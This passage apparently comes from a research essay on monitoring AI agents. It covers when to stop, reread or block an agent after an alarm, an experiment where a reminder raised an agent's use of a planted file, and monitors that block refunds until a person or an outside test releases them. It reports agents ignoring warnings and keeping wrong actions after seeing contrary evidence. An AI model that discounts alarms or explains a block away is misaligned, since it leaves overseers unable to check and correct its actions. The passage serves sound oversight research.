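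The same condition applies to the runs that trigger an alarm, with p now the share of those runs that would fail. If p is one in five, the share of failing runs that a response rescues must be more than four times the share of successful runs that it spoils. Rereading a record should easily meet this condition because it spoils almost no runs. Stopping can't meet it, since a stopped run never succeeds. But the condition treats every failure as equally bad, and a refund to the wrong person is usually worse than a late one. Stopping is therefore still worthwhile when the next action would be expensive and hard to reverse.

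### An alarm in the conversation or outside it

The simplest alarm is a message in the agent's own conversation. Engländer and colleagues tried something close to this. When gpt-oss-120b first came across the planted file, software added a message prompting it to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant to the task. The share of all runs in which the agent used the solution rose from 37% to 53%, and task success rose from 55.9% to 60.0%.

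That is a large effect for one general reminder. But the software could detect exactly when the file had appeared, so the reminder was never late and never a false alarm. Assuming the agent saw the file about as often as before, it still ignored the file in roughly a third of the runs where it saw it. A real monitor would be late or wrong much of the time, and the agent would have good reason to discount its warnings.

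One clear advantage of putting the alarm in the conversation is that the agent can interpret it using the context of the task. If a search returns nothing because the customer gave an old order number, that context may be enough for the agent to treat the empty result as fine. An outside monitor that receives only the surprise score would delay the run unnecessarily.

Software outside the agent can block its next call when an alarm goes off, so the alarm works even if the agent ignores it. EOCV does something similar when it discards the rest of a plan after a mismatch. This approach suits the confident agents in the phone experiments, which kept their wrong actions after reading the evidence against them. The drawback is that a false alarm blocks a good run.

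None of these experiments compares the two directly, but a combination seems sensible. The monitor could block only calls that change something, such as refunds, and leave the agent free to read records. It could also tell the agent which part of the return differed from the forecast, since specific messages helped most in Dubey's retries. Most false alarms would then lead only to a few extra lookups. Deciding when to release the refund is the difficult part. If the agent only has to explain the difference away, the decision rests with the same agent that may have missed the problem, so the release should depend on a person or on a test the agent doesn't control.
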